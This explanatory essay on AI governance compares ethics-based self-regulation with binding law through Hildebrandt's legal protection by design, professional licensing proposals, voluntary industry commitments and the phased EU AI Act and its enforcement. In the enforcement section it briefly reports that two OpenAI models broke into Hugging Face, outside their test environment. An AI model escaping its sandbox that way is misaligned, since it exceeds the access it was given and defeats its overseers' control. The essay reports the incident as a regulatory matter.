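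Legal protection by design shares part of the same fault, because an engineer's interpretation still gets into the software and governs people's options until someone successfully objects. Its advantage is that a regulator or court can overrule the engineer. Cookie banners show how much depends on this power. Moraes treats them as an example of legal protection by design, yet many use deceptive layouts to obtain consent.

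Hildebrandt tests the approach on an imaginary system that helps officials decide who qualifies for social benefits. She bases it on the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the tax authority's software treated nationality as a sign of possible fraud. The authority wrongly reclaimed benefits from tens of thousands of families, and the government resigned over this in January 2021.

Engineers who followed only ethical principles might check such a system's data for bias and set up an internal review board. Under legal protection by design, as Moraes describes it, the authority must also assess the effects on fundamental rights in advance and keep logs. A parent can then demand an explanation, complain to a regulator and go to court, which can examine the logs as evidence.

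Discrimination was already illegal in the Netherlands during the scandal, and parents could sue. But until 2019 the highest administrative court upheld the strict rule under which a small error could cost a family its entire benefit. Better records would have helped parents prove their case, but the judges would still have had to change their reading of the law.

Legal protection by design also assumes that someone will build the system. Hildebrandt's more recent advice concerns whether to build it at all. *Mireille Hildebrandt over recht, de rechtstaat, kunstmatige intelligentie en ethiek* (Baijens, 2026) introduces an interview in which Hildebrandt asks three questions about any innovation. She asks what problem it solves and for whom, what problem it leaves unsolved and whose problem that is, and what new problems it creates and for whom.

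In her 2020 book, she had asked much the same question about proposals to make AI systems legal persons, but without the words "for whom". Those words matter because making software liable for the damage it causes could benefit different parties. It might help a victim who cannot prove that anyone was at fault, provided the software has insurance or funds of its own. It might also help the company that built the software, which could take bigger risks and leave the software liable for the damage.

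## The case for ethics, doubts about law, and the evidence

Hildebrandt's most serious opponents argue that law leaves many decisions open and that governments often know too little about AI to settle them well. They do not want companies to govern themselves without law.

### Ethics beyond compliance

The Italian philosopher Luciano Floridi, a member of the expert group that wrote the European guidelines, compares law to the rules of a game. A player who knows the rules can avoid illegal moves but still has to work out which moves are good. In *Soft Ethics and the Governance of the Digital* (2018), he therefore calls legal compliance necessary but insufficient. He uses "hard ethics" to mean moral argument about what the law should be, such as the case against apartheid, and "soft ethics" to mean deciding what to do beyond what an acceptable law requires. A company practises soft ethics when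 it pays its staff more than the legal minimum.

Floridi restricts soft ethics to places where the law is already morally acceptable. In 2018 he thought the EU qualified and the United States did not, because Americans still needed ethics to change their law. So an American company could not use his theory to argue that its good conduct made new laws unnecessary.

Hildebrandt could accept most of this, since she also leaves some lawful decisions to ethics. But the wage example makes soft ethics look simpler than it is, because a company that raises wages spends its own money. A lender that approves more applicants from poor districts might recover its losses by charging other borrowers more, and those borrowers may not share its idea of fairness. Hildebrandt's argument about closure applies to this decision even though it is legal and well meant. Floridi can reply that no legislature will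 ever settle every such question, and that someone at the lender still has to set the interest rate.

Experience has since brought Floridi closer to Hildebrandt's position. He sat on two of Google's advisory bodies, including an AI ethics board that the company dissolved in 2019, little more than a week after creating it. In *The End of an Era*, Floridi (2021) concludes that self-regulation was worth trying but did not work, and that law should replace it. He still sees a role for soft ethics in what companies do beyond obeying the law.

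Another defence of ethics challenges the first step of Hildebrandt's argument, that people have no agreed way to end ethical disagreements. Van Maanen (2022), in *AI Ethics, Ethics Washing, and the Need to Politicize Data Ethics*, thinks lists of principles are part of the problem. He recalls what Albert Jonsen and Stephen Toulmin observed on an American commission on medical research in the 1970s. Its members had very different religious and professional backgrounds but usually agreed about what to do in a specific case. They began to disagree when they discussed the principles behind their answers.

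If the same is true of AI, a committee might agree that a lender should not have refused a particular applicant, even if its members hold rival theories of fairness. Hildebrandt's COMPAS example suggests this will not always work, since people who had studied the same figures still disagreed about them. The commission also could only advise, and its recommendations became binding on researchers once the federal government turned them into regulations.

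### Could a profession do the work?

Ben Wagner, who had attacked ethics as an escape from regulation, later wrote a more constructive article with the legal scholar Sylvie Delacroix. In *Constructing a mutually supportive interface between ethics and regulation*, Delacroix and Wagner (2021) call ethics the "critical best friend" of legal regulation. They want professional bodies to develop ethical standards with the public and to punish members who break them.

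Their model is British medicine, where the law leaves some questions to doctors. Under a test from a 1957 case, a doctor is not negligent if a responsible body of doctors accepts what she did as proper, even if the judge disagrees. Doctors' professional standards have also become more demanding. Until 1995, guidance from the General Medical Council, which registers British doctors, mainly described misconduct for which they could lose their registration. The guidance then began to set out what good practice requires.

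Delacroix and Wagner also examine Bill 29, a 2019 proposal in Quebec to extend the licensing of engineers to some computing work. Microsoft and other companies lobbied against it. Delacroix and Wagner thought the bill was too broad because almost any software might have needed a licensed engineer. They suggested starting with risky uses, such as software for political campaigns.

Their proposal is compatible with much of what Hildebrandt wants, since they say it presupposes robust legislation. They disagree with her about how much a legislature should leave to the profession. Charles Foster and José Miola, two critics of the British test, argue that the more a medical decision is about ethics, the less reason there is to let medical ethics settle it, which is close to Hildebrandt's view. Delacroix and Wagner answer that professional standards need not be the private opinions of doctors if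 lay people help to write them. That answer is good only if the lay people can outvote or at least delay the professionals.

The American law professor Chinmayi Sharma would give engineers more power. In *AI's Hippocratic Oath* (2025), she argues that even a well-meaning government lacks the agility and expertise to deal with AI alone, and that people who sue technology companies rarely win. Her example is the hundreds of AI tools built in 2020 to help hospitals with COVID-19, some of which went from design to use within four weeks. Hospitals were already using the tools when reviewers found basic errors in their training or testing and concluded that none was ready for patients.

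Sharma proposes allowing only licensed engineers to build commercial AI products. The profession would write technical and ethical standards and discipline its own members. This would give an engineer a strong reason to refuse an order to release an untested tool, because she could lose her licence by obeying.

Hildebrandt also wants safeguards to shape a system before anyone uses it. But Sharma would leave ethical standards to the engineers, and Hildebrandt denies that engineers have the authority to set those standards for everyone else. Engineers know better than other people whether a diagnostic tool has been tested properly, but they have no similar expertise in judging which of COMPAS's errors are worse. Sharma's plan also depends on the government she distrusts, because a legislature would have to make the licence compulsory.

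### Does code displace law?

Ződi and Bódig (2025), in *Is Code Destined to Supersede Law?*, question how far code can compete with law. One of their examples is a golf club that used to penalise players for driving their carts off the path, then bought GPS carts that cannot leave it. The players no longer have a rule to obey or break, but the people who set up the carts do. They must decide where the carts may go and can be responsible for the result. Ződi and Bódig conclude that rules still guide human conduct in such cases, but now guide designers and owners more than users.

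They therefore reject Hildebrandt's idea of "technological normativity", the idea that a device can impose norms nobody deliberately issued. They think this overlooks the intentions and legal duties of the device's designers. They also point out that much modern law already prescribes conduct in detail, for instance by requiring a building to have a certain kind of fire alarm. Software that enforces such a rule is a smaller break with legal tradition than it seems.

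Hildebrandt agrees that designers should have legal duties, and her concept of legal protection by design depends on them. Her argument requires only that code sometimes settles questions the law has left open, not that code will replace law. Ződi and Bódig describe many such cases. The EU's Digital Services Act, for example, requires online platforms to handle complaints and give reasons for their decisions, but largely leaves them to decide how far free expression extends on their sites. Ződi and Bódig call this "outsourced law". Their article explains how code controls people better than she does, but it also gives her more reason to worry about who writes the rules.

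### Do voluntary commitments hold when they become costly?

The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a large society for computing professionals, has had a code of ethics since 1972. McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018), in *Does ACM’s Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?*, tested its effect on 63 students and 105 professional developers. The participants imagined that they had just joined a company as lead developer. About half, chosen at random, read that the company's culture rested on strong ethical standards. The others read that it rested on the ACM code, and saw a short version of the code. All the participants then chose what they would do in 11 situations, most taken from real dilemmas.

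The code made no statistically significant difference in any of the 11 situations. One was modelled on the Volkswagen scandal, in which the company installed software in its cars to cheat emissions tests. Among the professionals, 21 of the 49 who had seen the code would have written such software, compared with 21 of the 56 who had not.

The experiment was too small to rule out a moderate effect. On the Volkswagen question, the two groups of professionals would have had to differ by about 20 percentage points for the result to count as significant. The control group had also read a reminder about ethics. McNamara and colleagues cite six studies from other fields in which people made fewer unethical decisions when they had a code, and two that found no significant effect. Participants only said what they would do, and following the code would have required no sacrifice from them. The experiment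 is therefore weak evidence of how developers behave when their employer is pressing them to finish a product.

In 2023 the White House obtained eight voluntary commitments from 15 AI companies, and Apple joined in 2024. The companies promised, among other things, to have outsiders test their models and to protect the models' weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scored all 16 companies on what each had published about itself by the end of 2024.

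The average score was 53 percent. OpenAI came first with 83 percent and Apple last with 13 percent. The average for protecting weights was only 17 percent, and 11 companies scored zero.

These figures do not measure the share of promises that the companies kept. A company may protect its weights well and say nothing about it, since the details could help a thief. Other scores are too generous. Many companies got full marks for labelling AI-generated images and sound because they did not make models that produce them. The scores also cannot show whether a company acted because of its promise or would have done the same without it.

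The study is more informative about accountability. The White House set up no way to monitor the commitments, so outsiders still could not check many of them more than a year later. Wang and colleagues recommend making voluntary commitments more precise and verifiable, and do not conclude that they are useless. Verification would let the public know when a company had broken its word, but it would not give the public a say in what the company promised or stop the company from withdrawing the promise.

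Google kept a promise at some cost and later withdrew it. Its 2018 principles listed applications it would not pursue, including weapons and surveillance that violates international norms. That October it declined to bid for a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to 10 billion dollars, partly because it could not be sure the work would fit the principles. In February 2025 it removed the list. Google executives James Manyika and Demis Hassabis explained in a blog post that countries were competing for leadership in AI and that democracies should lead. They wanted companies and governments that shared democratic values to work together, including on national security.

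In 2023 Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, promised to pause the development of more powerful models if its safety measures fell behind. It dropped its unilateral commitments to pause in February 2026, arguing that if one careful developer stopped while others carried on, the developers with the weakest safeguards would set the pace.

Hildebrandt's two phone shops face this problem, which she would solve with a law that binds both. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for similar legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026). It would require risk assessments and outside testing and let the government block risky training, though he opposed a general pause.

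The two reversals show that a company can withdraw even a prominent commitment once its leaders think keeping it does more harm than good. They do not show how often this happens, since promises that companies keep attract less attention. The reasons may have been good, but the people affected could not vote on the changes or challenge the reasons in court.

### Does enacted law deliver settled rules?

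Legislatures change their minds too. The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, bans some uses of AI and imposes duties on "high-risk" systems, including those that score people's creditworthiness. It has separate rules for general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots. The law firm CMS (2026) notes that these rules apply in phases, and a set of amendments known as the AI Omnibus has changed the timetable:

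| Rules | Original date | Current date |
|---|---|---|
| First bans, for example on social scoring | 2 February 2025 | unchanged |
| Duties for general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | unchanged |
| Transparency, for example telling people that they are talking to a machine | 2 August 2026 | unchanged for most duties |
| Bans on systems that generate child abuse material or intimate images without consent | none | 2 December 2026 |
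| Stand-alone high-risk systems | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk systems inside regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The Slovenian regulator AKOS's *digital omnibus on artificial intelligence* describes the new bans, and Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* sets out the postponement. The postponement covers the lender's credit scoring, which is a stand-alone high-risk system, so an applicant must wait until December 2027 for the Act's safeguards, though data protection and anti-discrimination law still apply.

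The delay was bad for legal certainty. The amendments took effect on 27 July 2026, only six days before the rules for stand-alone systems would have applied, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. A lender that had prepared on time had already spent money that less careful competitors could put off spending.

How the EU made the change is easier to defend. The European Commission published its proposal in November 2025, and the elected Parliament and the member states' governments had to approve it. Opponents had eight months to object. Ordinary people may have had little influence, but Google's customers had no comparable chance to object before the company deleted its list.

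Enforcement has only just begun. Stan (2026) explains in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models and restrict access to them since 2 August 2026. It can also fine their providers up to 3 percent of global turnover or 15 million euros. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August.

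In July, OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face, which was outside their test environment. In *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, a report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, Gao (2026) quotes Brando Benifei, who had helped steer the Act through Parliament, complaining that the EU learned of the break-in from a company blog post. By October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) described incidents at AI companies as the first test of enforcement. In November, Uuk (2026) reported in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents.

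Questions are a modest result, and four months is too short a time to show whether the law makes AI safer. But the Commission can demand documents and fine companies that withhold them, whereas Wang and colleagues had to rely on what companies chose to publish. The lender's applicants will depend largely on national authorities, which will supervise most high-risk systems. Gao notes that by March 2026, seven months after the deadline, only eight of the 27 member states had told the Commission whom to contact about this supervision.

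The Act also leaves companies much to decide. In an abstract reproduced in Legal Theory Blog's *Ho-Dac on The EU AI Act* (2026), Marion Ho-Dac argues that the Act aims to protect fundamental rights partly through the methods of product safety. She thinks rights protection and product safety can be combined. One difficulty is that a person can claim a right in court, while a company first measures and reduces the risk to that right by its own methods.

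A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, explains how providers of general-purpose models can comply with the Act. The Act requires providers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce serious risks, and the code explains how. Independent experts drafted it with comments from companies, researchers and civil society. Providers that sign the code can use it to show that they comply, while those that refuse, as Meta did, must show this in some other way.

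In Internet Policy Review, Oleart and Flores Moleón (2026) compare the Act, the code and the 2019 ethics guidelines, asking what future is promised in each and who is treated as entitled to govern safety. They find that technology companies increasingly act as "co-stewards of regulation", and warn of regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it supervises.

A comparison of texts can show how the EU divides responsibility, but not whether companies weakened a particular rule or whether officials working alone would have written a better one. Even so, the finding poses a problem for Hildebrandt's argument, because the regulated companies help to settle what the law requires of them. Unlike the White House commitments, the code is backed by a binding duty, and the EU's Court of Justice has the final say on what that duty means. But the court can rule only if somebody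 brings a case. A provider that has signed the code has little reason to do so, and a member of the public may find it hard to show that the dispute concerns her directly enough to be heard.
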